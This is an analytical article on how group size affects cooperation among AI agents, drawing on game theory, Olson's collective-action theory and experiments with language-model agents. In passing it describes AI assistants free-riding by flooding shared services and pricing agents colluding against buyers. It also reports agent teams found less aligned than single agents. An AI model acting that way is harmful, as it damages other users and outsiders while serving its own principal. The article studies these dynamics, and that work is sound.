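# How cooperation among AI agents changes as their numbers grow

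## What it means for a population of AI agents to grow

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts for someone. It might book appointments, submit computing jobs, write code or make purchases. Agents often need the same things, such as a calendar, a budget or a web service, and how well the group does depends on whether its members leave enough for the others. Social scientists have asked for decades whether people in that position cooperate less when there are more of them. The same question about AI agents is newer, and the number of agents is rising fast. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

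### One service, many users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a web service called by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. The service has a rate limit, and it slows down for everyone when too many requests arrive. An assistant can send requests as fast as possible, which gets its own user's work done sooner, or it can hold back. If one assistant out of several hundred floods the service, its user gains and other users barely notice the delay. If most assistants do it, every user waits longer than if all had held back.

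This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do or as long as enough others cooperate, yet all do better if enough cooperate. Cooperating here means holding back, and not cooperating is usually called defecting. An assistant that floods a service which stays fast only because others hold back is free-riding, taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. The user is the assistant's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Willis and colleagues point out that the assistant decides too quickly and too often for the principal to approve each request, so in practice the principal can oversee only the general policy.

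That policy can fall between "always" and "never". Many people and programs practise conditional cooperation, meaning that they cooperate if, and to the extent that, others do. When Willis and colleagues asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 for altruistic strategies in a game of this kind, one typical program cooperated in the first round, and in later rounds whenever at least half of the others had cooperated in the previous round. Below half, it cooperated with a probability that fell in steps from 0.7 to 0.25.

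A conditional cooperator has to know what the others did. Finding out who did what is called monitoring, and it takes work. For the web service, someone would have to collect and read the request logs. Every user benefits when somebody catches the heavy users, so each has a reason to leave the work to the rest. Economists call this second-order free-riding, a term that also covers leaving the burden of punishment to others. A separate obstacle is anonymity, which means that an action cannot be tied to an agent that others will recognise later. An assistant may infer from slow responses that many others are flooding the service without knowing which ones, so it can respond to the crowd but cannot single out an offender. The members may also have unequal stakes, meaning they differ in what they gain from the shared good, what they can contribute or what power they hold. For example, one user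 has a deadline tonight while another is copying an archive that could wait a week.

Load on real services can grow rapidly. GitHub, the largest host of software code, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, reprinted in part in Tsai's *GitHub Outage* (2026), GitHub's technology chief, Fedorov (2026), attributed it to a failure to add capacity before demand outgrew it. Monthly commits, the saved changes to code, had gone from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* connects the growth to coding agents and reports that GitHub first planned for ten times its capacity and then, by February 2026, for thirty times. This is evidence of load but not of free-riding, because a service can run out of capacity even when every agent asks only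 for what it needs.

### The three games behind most of the evidence

It is hard to tell outside the laboratory whether an agent is acting from need or greed, so researchers mostly replace the service with a simple game in which they know what each choice is worth. Three games are common, and the versions below come from Willis and colleagues. In each game, *n* players choose simultaneously between cooperating and defecting, for 20 rounds. After each round, every player learns how many others cooperated but not which ones. The number of cooperators is n_c.

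In the public goods game each player has one unit, to contribute or to keep. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor *k* and shares the result equally among all members, contributors or not:

payoff = n_c·k/n, plus 1 for a defector.

With six players and *k* = 2, each player ends the round with 1 if nobody contributes and 2 if everyone does. If only three contribute, they end with 1 each and the others with 2. A contributor gives up one unit and gets back *k*/*n*, here a third of a unit. Economists call this the marginal per-capita return (MPCR). It stays below 1 as long as *k* is smaller than *n*, so a player ends with more by defecting, whatever the others do. Yet each contribution in this example raises the group's total by one unit.

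*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) identifies two motives for defecting in such a game, greed and fear. A player can defect out of greed when many others cooperate and exploiting them pays more than joining them, or out of fear when few others cooperate and a contributor would do worse than a defector. The public goods game has both. The review also defines a minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. In the six-player example that number is four, because three contributors would each receive exactly 1, the same as if everybody had kept their unit.

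The collective-risk dilemma has a threshold. A group must reach a contribution target or risk a loss for everyone. In the version of Willis and colleagues the loss is a benefit *k* that all members forgo if fewer than *m* of them contribute:

payoff = *k* if n_c is at least *m* (otherwise 0), plus 1 for a defector.

They set *k* = 2 and *m* at half the group, rounded up. With four players, two contributors are enough. Those two receive 2 each and the two free-riders receive 3 each, for a total of 10, the highest possible. Four contributors produce only 8, because two of the contributions add nothing. If only one player contributes, that player ends with 0 and the others with 1 each. The total is then 3, less than the 4 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

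Contributing is sometimes the better choice in this game. A player who expects exactly *m* – 1 others to contribute earns 2 by joining them and 1 by staying out. Games with a threshold therefore have many equilibria, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes. An equilibrium is an outcome that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Part of the difficulty is settling who contributes, because a single round with four players has seven equilibria in which nobody randomises: either no one contributes, or any one of the six possible pairs does.

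A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery or a rate-limited service, that many can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces for the rest. The game keeps track of that stock, *S*, from round to round:

payoff = S/(2n) for a cooperator, and twice as much for a defector.

After each harvest, the remaining stock grows back, up to a maximum. Four players start with a full stock of 16 units. If all show restraint and take 2 each, the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one of them takes 4 instead, the remaining 6 grow back to only 13.5, leaving less for everyone in the next round, including the player who took more. If all four take 4, nothing is left to regrow and no one can harvest again. Because each round's harvest affects the next round's stock, an agent can base its choices on the size of the stock as well as on the other players.

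Studies sometimes use the same name for games with different rules, so a cooperation rate from one version does not carry over to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model plays against a single scripted partner, a group that fails in the collective-risk game suffers its loss only with some probability, and a common-pool resource that falls below a collapse threshold stays depleted, even if some of it remains.

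To compare games and group sizes, Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, a group's total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 1 the best. In the public goods game, a group scores 0 when everyone defects. In the collective-risk dilemma, a group scores 0 when it misses its target by one contributor, and a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores about 0.24.

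### Four quantities that can grow

"More agents" can refer to group size, population size, the number of principals or the number of distinct underlying models. These often rise together but have different effects, and an experiment that varies one of them may reveal little about the others.

Group size is the number of agents whose choices affect one another's payoffs in a single interaction. Willis and colleagues test groups of 4 to 256. In a real service, engineers partly determine the group size. Tsai also reprints a comment on the GitHub outage in which the engineer Alejandro Forero Cuervo argues for isolating traffic, so that a client who overloads the system affects no other client. If the isolation worked perfectly, a service with a million users would be a million groups of one, and none of them would face a dilemma.

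Population size is the number of agents from which the groups that interact are drawn. It can rise from hundreds to millions while each agent still meets only three others at a time. The formula for an agent's payoff in a given round stays the same, although the agent may be less likely to meet the same partners again. Population size also matters for payoff-based imitation, in which agents, or the users who choose them, copy those who earn more. Willis and colleagues simulate this process with a fixed population of 512 users and find that groups of 64 end up with much lower welfare than groups of 4.

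The third quantity is the number of principals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had 4 to 16 simulated researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which language-model services measure use. The budget was too small for all their jobs. When a single Claude Opus 5 agent served all the researchers, it completed work worth 64% of the best achievable value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the team reached 30% if the agents could message one another and 7% if they could not. The researchers, who were the principals, had the same wishes in every arrangement. However, each separate agent answered to only one researcher and started without seeing all the requests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conflict of interest.

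Paliskara and colleagues also found that agents in larger teams often did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In this comparison, the number of agents, the number of principals and the size of the group all rose together, and the larger teams worked on different scenarios.

At the other extreme, a thousand copies of a model may work for one principal with one objective, and they need not face a social dilemma. In the setting Du and colleagues describe as fully cooperative, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Agents that learn from a shared reward still cannot easily tell what each of them contributed, and some become idle. Small changes in incentives can also bring the dilemma back. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players all want to win.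 Once each player also earns a bonus per goal, a striker may shoot when a pass would be better for the team. If a rival offered a large enough sum to the first player to score an own goal, personal and collective interest would be directly opposed. The objective of each copy therefore matters, and a thousand copies that serve a thousand users can face the dilemma of the web service even though they are the same program.

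The reason to count distinct underlying models separately is that agents that run on one model and read the same information tend to reach the same decision. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which 129 of 240 human participants averaged less than 60 minutes and no agent did. The study attributes the agents' persistent avoidance of the emptier road to the combination of identical models and a shared warning. People's habits differed more, which may partly explain why they spread out, though the experiment did not test this separately. A million agents running on three models may make far fewer than a million independent decisions.

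### Dilemmas and coordination problems

Crowding onto one road may come from a failure to coordinate, though it can look like selfishness. In pure coordination, all parties' interests agree, so nobody has to give anything up. The only difficulty is making choices that fit together, as when drivers must all settle on the same side of the road.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a case close to this. Each agent had one job to complete before a deadline, on either of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when server A could process six and server B two. The agents had just received proof that A was working again after a failure. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and had a description of how A could recover, all nine chose A in every one of 24 trials, so three jobs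 failed while B went unused. With the other eight at A, an agent had a two-in-three chance of success there but was certain to succeed at B, so moving would have helped both its own user and the group.

The agents' interests partly conflicted, since there were nine jobs for eight places, but greed does not explain this outcome. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without telling them how to use them. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members received different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members all received the same number. The overall share of requests sent to each server barely changed. Numbering the agents would not help in the public goods game, where a player who knows exactly what everyone else will do still earns more by defecting.

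Many practical cases mix the two problems. The researchers who share a token budget have competing interests, but Paliskara and colleagues recovered much of the loss without changing whom the agents served. They added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. In groups of four and eight users, teams of Claude agents with a lead did better than a single agent serving everybody, even when the lead could only give advice. Much of the loss in these smaller teams therefore seems to have come from nobody setting priorities. The lead also helped the largest teams, but they still did worse than the single agent.

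Cooperation in any of these senses takes place among the agents in a group, but it may help or harm people outside the group. When assistants limit their use of a busy web service, they also keep it fast for people who use it by hand. When pricing agents all refrain from undercutting one another, they solve a social dilemma among sellers, but buyers pay higher prices. Even a team with a single goal can raise this problem. Paliskara and colleagues cite simulations of consulting and software firms in which teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, meaning less faithful to the standards people want them to follow.

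## Theory: how group size changes the incentive to contribute

### Olson's argument

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists had assumed that they would, much as one person pursues a personal interest. The economist Mancur Olson modelled the problem on sellers who would all gain from a higher price. When many small firms compete, a firm that cuts its output to support the price loses sales, while every firm benefits from the higher price. Each firm therefore keeps producing, and all of them earn less than they could. Olson argued that members of trade unions, lobbies and other organisations are in the same position.

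He defined a collective good as something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. For example, a tariff protects every producer in an industry, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. A contributor therefore pays the full cost of a contribution but receives only part of the benefit. If a good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction *F* of that value gains from buying it alone only if *F* × *V* is larger than *C*. If the good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group, one of five equal members would receive 200 and be willing to pay for all of it, but one of twenty would receive only 50 and would not be willing to.

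Even a member who is willing to pay will usually buy too little, because they stop when the next unit costs more than their own share of its value, though it may be worth far more to the group. When members have equal shares, the shortfall grows as each share shrinks.

Olson sorted groups by how much one member matters, which depends partly on group size. In what he called a privileged group, at least one member would gain from providing the good alone, so somebody probably will. In an intermediate group, no member would gain from doing so, but the group is small enough that members notice whether another has contributed. If one stops contributing, the others may stop too, and fear of this may keep everyone contributing. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. In a large, or latent, group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody else. Nobody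 reacts when a member fails to contribute, so members no longer have that reason to keep contributing. Large groups are also harder to organise, because someone must find the members, bargain over who contributes and run any resulting organisation.

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". For latent groups, he proposed selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual has contributed. He pointed out that, despite the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history had been able to support itself on voluntary payments, and that states therefore tax. Unions press for compulsory membership, and large associations attract members with services that only members can use. Selective incentives require someone to find out who contributed, so they bring back the burden of monitoring.

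### The own return

In a public goods game with the multiplier *k* set at 2, a player who contributes one unit gets 2/*n* back from that contribution. This return falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the player's net loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. If everyone contributes, each player still ends up with 2 units instead of 1, whatever the group size.

If a contributor's own return instead stays at 0.5 as the group grows, each contributed unit is worth 2 units in total to a group of four and 32 to a group of 64. The table compares the two cases, and its "break-even" columns give the minimum viable coalition size.

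| Group size | Own return, *k* = 2 | Payoff if all contribute | Break-even | Own return, held fixed | Payoff if all contribute | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 2 | 33 | 0.5 | 32 | 3 |

If the multiplier is fixed, contributors get back more than they put in only when more than half the group contributes, but three contributors are enough at any group size if the return each agent gets from its own contribution is fixed instead.

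A purely selfish player contributes nothing in either case, whether the group has four members or 64, because the own return is always below 1. In a single round of this game, size can matter only to players who have some other motive. Suppose a player values a unit that another player receives at some fraction of a unit of its own. With *k* = 2, contributing becomes worthwhile once that fraction exceeds 0.33 in a group of four and 0.49 in a group of 64. With the own return fixed at 0.5, the fraction needed drops from 0.33 in the group of four to 0.016 in the group of 64. Slight concern for others would then be enough to produce full cooperation in the larger group but none in the smaller one.

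*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, restates Olson's claim in these terms and then tests it in the laboratory on groups of up to 100 people. It attributes the difficulty to the tiny return that members of large groups typically get from their own contributions, rather than to the number of members itself.

Whether sharing uses up the good determines which half of the table applies. When an assistant leaves capacity free on a busy web service, the other users divide it, so each gets less as their number grows. But when someone repairs a fault in the service, every user gets the full benefit, no matter how many there are.

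### Goods that sharing does not use up

Olson knew of this distinction. He called a good exclusive if newcomers benefit at the expense of existing members, such as sales at a high price, and inclusive if the supply of benefits grows with the group, such as a tax cut that a lobby wins for a whole industry. In a footnote, he allowed that a very large group might obtain a little of a good whose cost stayed constant as millions joined. He dismissed this case as trivial in practice, but his critics based their objections on it.

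Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, separated two effects of adding members. The first is an income effect. Others' contributions make each member better off, and people who are better off want more of most things, including the shared good. Members therefore cut their own contributions by less than the others add, so the total rises. The second is a congestion effect, which pushes the total down because each member gets less of a good that must be divided. Chamberlin found that provision increases with group size for inclusive goods and decreases for exclusive ones.

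A small example shows which of Olson's predictions still hold. Suppose each member has 100 units and cares equally about a given percentage increase in private spending and in the shared good. A member who contributes will then give until their private spending equals the total supply of the good. One person alone buys 50 units. Two people contribute about 33 each, for a total of 67. Ten contribute 9 each, for a total of 91, and a hundred contribute 1 each, for a total of 99. The total rises with every new member, contrary to Olson's prediction. But individual contributions fall, as he expected, and the total becomes a smaller fraction of what would be best for the group, which is for everyone to give 50. Ten members supply 91 units when they should supply 500, and a hundred supply 99 when they should supply 5,000. If the members had to divide the good, each person's share would fall from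 33 units in a group of two to 1 unit in a group of a hundred.

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, made the same point by asking whether a good costs more to provide when more people share it. Their examples came from university computing. Suppose half the members of a department want to use a terminal at any one time, and all terminals must be in a public room. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. A researcher who buys one terminal for $500 improves her own chance of finding a free one by 0.1 in the small department and by 0.01 in the large one. To justify the purchase, she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one, so Olson is right in this case.

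Oliver and Marwell had also needed simulation software, which was licensed for the whole computer. The number of other people who might use it did not affect whether it was worth buying, so they bought it and put it in a public file. They argued that most causes of interest to social scientists resemble the software more than the terminals. A campaign for a law costs its supporters about the same whether the law benefits a thousand people or a million, and a larger public contains more potential supporters. They also cited research on American campuses that found the size of the student body to be the only significant predictor of demonstrations.

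Both objections leave Olson's claim intact for goods that members must divide. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenged it for these goods too. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The crucial assumption is that each additional unit of effort is harder for a person to give than the last. For example, giving up a tenth evening in a month for a campaign is harder than giving up the first.

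If a group doubles in size and must divide its prize equally, each member's reward halves. When the cost of effort rises with its square, each member then works half as hard, so the group's total effort stays the same. When the cost rises with the cube of effort, each member's effort falls only to about 71% of its earlier level, and the total rises by 41%. (These figures ignore further changes in effort as the odds of winning change.) Esteban and Ray proved that when costs rise faster than the square of effort, the larger group is more likely to win even if the prize is wholly private. When costs rise more slowly, the larger group still has the advantage if enough of the prize benefits every member in full.

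However, individual effort falls with group size in Esteban and Ray's model too, and when members divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group has a lower expected payoff, even though the group wins more often. The effect of group size also depends on what people contribute. Esteban and Ray expect marginal costs to rise steeply for those who give time, since a day has only 24 hours, and less steeply for well-off groups that give money. By the same logic, marginal costs might rise steeply for an AI agent with a fixed token allowance and less steeply for one that can buy more tokens at a constant price.

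Olson's prediction about individuals has therefore held up much better than his prediction about groups. In all of these models, a typical member contributes less as the group grows, but the total contribution can still rise. The total is most likely to fall when each member gets less of the good as more members share it and contributors face roughly constant costs.

### When one contributor is enough

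Some goods need only one contributor. If a shared program crashes, one report to the maintainers may be enough, and a second adds nothing. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* players can volunteer at a cost *c*. Everyone receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one player volunteers, and nothing otherwise.

Unlike in the public goods game, a selfish player here would volunteer if sure that nobody else would. This game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, and a larger group does no harm in any of them. But identical players who cannot communicate have no way to choose the volunteer, so the natural prediction for them is the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone abstains with the same probability *q*.

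A player randomises only if both choices pay the same. Volunteering yields *b* – *c* for certain. Abstaining yields *b* unless all of the other *n* – 1 players abstain too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*–1). Setting the two equal gives

*b* – *c* = *b*(1 – *q*^(*n*–1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*–1)).

The chance that nobody volunteers is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*–1)), which rises as the group grows. If the cost *c* is half the benefit *b*, each of two players volunteers with probability 0.5, and the chance that nobody does is 0.25. With ten players, each volunteers with probability 0.07, and the chance that nobody does is 0.46. This chance approaches 0.5 as the group grows further.

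Each player's average payoff is *b* – *c* at every group size. In larger groups, players receive help less often but also volunteer less often, and the two effects on their payoff cancel exactly. Anyone outside the group who depends on the help, such as the victim of an accident with many bystanders, is worse off as the group grows.

The evidence supports only half of the prediction. Reviewing the experiments, Ginzburg (2025) notes in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but that experimenters typically don't find the predicted fall in the chance that somebody volunteers. Oliver and Marwell had earlier given the example of a power failure. Many people leave it to others to call the electricity company, yet somebody nearly always calls, and the number of calls usually rises with the number of homes affected.

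Ginzburg suggests that the explanation is that a volunteer always succeeds in the standard game, whereas in practice people may have to make an effort to remember or concentrate, and success becomes a matter of degree. Ginzburg's own model concerns voters who look for a fact and pass it on to their contacts. When people have more contacts, each searches less, but there are more searchers. If successful searches tend to succeed early, the extra searchers more than make up for the reduced effort, and voters end up better informed. If the fact usually takes sustained work to find, they end up less informed. By the same reasoning, the chance of finding a volunteer could rise or fall with group size, depending on the task.

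### Thresholds and the chance of being pivotal

When a good needs several contributors, a player has to worry about too few others joining as well as about too many. A contribution changes the result only if it is pivotal, which means that exactly one more contributor is needed to reach the threshold. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, worked out how this chance depends on group size when contributors get no refund after a failure. With a threshold of *m*, and with every player contributing with probability *p*, a player is indifferent when

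(number of ways to choose *m* – 1 of the *n* – 1 others) × *p*^(*m*–1) × (1 – *p*)^(*n*–*m*) = *c*/*b*.

The left-hand side is the chance of being pivotal. It is zero if nobody or everybody contributes, with a single peak in between. For any threshold above one, the equation therefore has two solutions or none, apart from a borderline case with one. Nobody contributing is also always an equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña follow the solution with the higher *p*, which is the best for all players among the equilibria where everyone behaves alike.

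As the group grows and the threshold stays the same, individual participation, average payoff and the chance of reaching the threshold all provably fall, sometimes abruptly. With a threshold of six contributors and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 have some chance of success. In a group of 23 or more, the probability that one member's contribution decides the outcome is always below 0.2, so no one has a reason to contribute and the chance of success is zero.

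Large groups can still succeed often, though. With a threshold of two and the same cost, each of four players contributes with probability 0.69, and they succeed about 91% of the time. As the group grows, the success rate falls towards 72%. Once the group is large, adding members also lowers the average number of contributors at this cost. If contributing costs less than about 11% of the benefit, adding members raises that number instead, so the group spends more in total but succeeds less often.

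Cooperation is harder to sustain when the threshold rises with the group, as in the collective-risk game of Willis and colleagues, where half the members must contribute. A player gives up 1 to contribute and gains 2 if the group meets the threshold, so contributing is worthwhile only if it has at least a 50% chance of deciding the outcome. If all players contribute independently with the same probability, that chance is at most 44% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64. Players who choose this way therefore cannot sustain cooperation in a single round, even in a group of four.

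These results all assume that players cannot take different roles. If a group can settle which *m* players will contribute, each of them is certain to be pivotal and gains by contributing, at any group size. Groups can divide roles by numbering the agents, which helped in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, or through repeated play, which lets players adjust to what happened in earlier rounds.

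### Unequal stakes

The groups so far have had identical members, but inequality can overturn the predictions. In the earlier example, a good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to a group of twenty. With equal shares of 50, nobody buys it. If one member's share is 200 and the other nineteen receive about 42 each, that member will buy the good for everyone. Olson therefore expected unequal groups to provide collective goods more readily than equal groups of the same size.

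This arrangement leads to what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Once the largest member has bought as much of the good as it wants, the smaller members have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Bargaining is unlikely to change this. The largest member can threaten to cut back unless the others pay, but they have little reason to believe the threat, because cutting back would hurt the largest member more than it would hurt them. Olson thought this pattern could explain why large countries seemed to pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. He added that the burden is limited, because a member that has already spent heavily on the good has less left and becomes less willing to buy more.

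When members differ in their interests and resources, a larger group can also be more likely to provide a shared good, because it is more likely to include someone with unusually high stakes. Oliver and Marwell give the example of connecting a university computer to BITNET, an early international network, when one user must pay the whole fee. If one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money, about 10% of sites with 10 users will have a connection, compared with about 60% of sites with 100 users and nearly all sites with 1,000.

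A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagined users contributing to a $125 software package that everybody could use. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people at any group size. If the amounts people are willing to give instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of $5 and a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most willing people can cover the price in a group of 100. In a group of 10,000 it takes only 16, because there are more people at the generous end. Fewer contributors are easier to find and coordinate, which weakens Olson's argument that large groups must be hard to organise.

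The effect of this committed minority depends on how contributions turn into results. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira describe two cases in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*. When the first contributions achieve the most, a few highly interested people tend to supply the good and the rest do nothing. When early contributions achieve little by themselves but make later ones more productive, the same few people may make the early contributions and thereby draw in many others. Inequality can therefore lead to either widespread free-riding or widespread participation.

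In *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Large Economy* (1988), the economist James Andreoni examined what happens to private giving as a group grows without limit. In the earlier example, members contribute until their private spending equals the total supply of the good. If three such members have incomes of 80, 90 and 100, they contribute 12.5, 22.5 and 32.5 units respectively. In a group of thirty with ten people at each income, the total supply reaches 91. This exceeds the incomes of those with 80 or 90, so they give nothing, and the ten richest give about 9 each. In a group of 3,000 with the same mix of incomes, the thousand richest give a tenth of a unit each.

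Andreoni showed that when people have the same tastes and their incomes vary continuously, the fraction who give shrinks towards zero as the group grows, until only those with the highest incomes contribute. Total giving approaches a finite limit, and the average gift approaches zero. But real charities receive money from people at many income levels. Andreoni concluded that a model in which donors care only about how much of the good exists explains giving poorly, and that some donors must also value the act of giving itself.

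## Theory: reciprocity, monitoring and anonymity in large groups

### Retaliation when everyone can see everyone

Olson thought that members of a small group might keep contributing for fear that the others would stop if they did. The theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round, shows when that fear is enough. Suppose a group plays the public goods game, and every member sees what every other member does. All of them follow one rule: contribute until somebody fails to, and never contribute again after that. Nobody knows which round will be the last. (If they did, selfish players would defect in it whatever had happened before, so the threat would carry no weight in the round before that, and so on back to the start.)

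Whether the rule holds depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit that arrives next round. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. A defector keeps its unit and forgoes the return on it, for an immediate gain of 1 – *k*/*n*. From the next round on, everyone receives 1 instead of *k*. That loss of *k* – 1 per round is worth δ(*k* – 1)/(1 – δ) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain when

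δ ≥ (*n* – *k*)/(*k*(*n* – 1)).

With *k* = 2, the threshold rises from 0.33 in a group of four to 0.49 in a group of 64, and approaches 0.5 as the group grows further. A defector gains more in a larger group, but never more than one unit, and it loses one unit per round once cooperation collapses, whatever the group's size. If a member's return on its own contribution stays at 0.5 instead, the threshold is 1/(*n* – 1), which falls from 0.33 to 0.016 over the same range, because each member loses more when cooperation collapses in a larger group.

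Group size alone does little to weaken retaliation. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, credit Pecorino (1999) with showing that cooperation can survive even in an infinitely large group under perfect monitoring. Members need not know who defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which players learn only whether anybody defected, one bit of information per round, and the patience they need to sustain cooperation is the same at every group size.

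### When members make mistakes

These results change once members make mistakes. Suppose each agent that means to contribute fails to do so 1% of the time, perhaps because a message gets lost. All *n* members then contribute with probability 0.99^*n*. A contribution helps preserve cooperation only if nobody fails to contribute in the same round, so the discount factor must be at least the earlier threshold divided by 0.99^*n*.

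| Group size | Discount factor needed without slips | Chance of a round without a slip | Average round of the first slip | Discount factor needed with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1 | none is high enough |

With more than 70 members, no amount of patience makes it worthwhile to contribute under this rule. Even in the group of 64, where very patient members would contribute, cooperation lasts about two rounds.

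Cooperation lasts longer under a more tolerant rule. If 64 members retaliate only when four or more fail to contribute in the same round, it lasts about 250 rounds on average. But this tolerance also makes deliberate defection less likely to trigger retaliation. A member who keeps its unit raises the chance of retaliation in that round only from 0.4% to 2.5%, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.98.

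Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that this trade-off becomes severe in very large groups. When the only sanction hits everybody, as a price war does, the number of future rounds that players must care about grows exponentially with the number of players. Either honest mistakes trigger the punishment too often, or one player's choice has almost no influence on whether the punishment happens.

### A model in which size first helps and then hurts

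Wang and Zudenkova consider groups whose members are sometimes unable to contribute. A programmer may not know how to fix a particular fault, or a member of a file-sharing network may not have the file that others want. In each round, each member has some probability of being able to help, and help from one member is enough for the whole group. Helping leaves the helper worse off in that round, so the only reason to help is to keep the arrangement going for later rounds, when the helper may need somebody else. Members see only whether help arrived, and if it did not, they all stop helping for a time.

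A larger group is more likely to contain someone who can help, so membership is worth more. But a member who shirks is less likely to set off the punishment, because somebody else will probably help instead.

Suppose each member can help one time in five, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1. Help raises payoffs by 5 for members who cannot provide it themselves and adds nothing for those who can. If the punishment is permanent, two members cannot sustain cooperation at any discount factor, because each can so rarely help the other. Three members need a discount factor of at least 0.78. A group of five has the lowest requirement, 0.64, which then rises to 0.75 for ten members and 0.96 for twenty.

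Wang and Zudenkova found this pattern only when helping requires a fairly large sacrifice. When the sacrifice is small, each additional member makes cooperation harder from the start. They suggest the trade-off could be one reason some online communities restrict membership once they become popular.

### Why reciprocity rarely gets started

A strategy may be stable once everybody follows it and still never become common. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined this problem in 1988 for strategies that spread when their followers do better than others, as happens in natural selection and in payoff-based imitation. Suppose a few conditional cooperators enter a population of defectors. They contribute in the first round to find out who else will. As Schonmann and Boyd (2016) explain in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, most find no other contributors,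 so they lose by contributing in that round and get no lasting cooperation in return.

Group size matters because a conditional cooperator needs more fellow cooperators in a larger group. Suppose one player in ten is a conditional cooperator who continues only if everyone else contributes, and groups form at random. The chance that all the other members of such a player's group are also conditional cooperators is one in ten in a pair, one in a thousand in a group of four, and one in a billion in a group of ten. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the 1988 result as predicting that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

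Relatedness helps because it brings cooperators together. Schonmann and Boyd argue that the earlier models understated this effect because they assumed a constant relatedness between members. In a population divided into groups, two members who share a gene through common descent are likely to have other group-mates who share it too, so cooperators cluster more than the models allowed. With this correction, strategies that require only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, and so allow the most free-riding, can spread with modest relatedness. Strategies that require nearly everyone to cooperate still need high relatedness.

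AI agents have no ancestry in this sense, but anything that puts agents with the same policy into the same group could have a similar effect. For example, a firm might deploy many copies of one assistant on a shared service.

### The cost of monitoring

If punishing everybody works badly in large groups, the alternative is to find out who defected and penalise only them. If all members monitor one another, the group needs *n*(*n* – 1)/2 links, one for each pair. That is 6 links for four members, 2,016 for 64 and 32,640 for 256. A central monitor needs only one link to each member, so a group of 256 needs 256 links.

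A central monitor can also save work by checking at random. Suppose it checks each member with probability 0.05 per round and fines anyone who did not contribute. A fine of 20 units makes the expected penalty one unit, which is more than a defector can gain at any group size when *k* = 2. In a group of 256, the monitor makes about 13 checks per round. The number of checks grows in proportion to the group, so the work per member stays constant.

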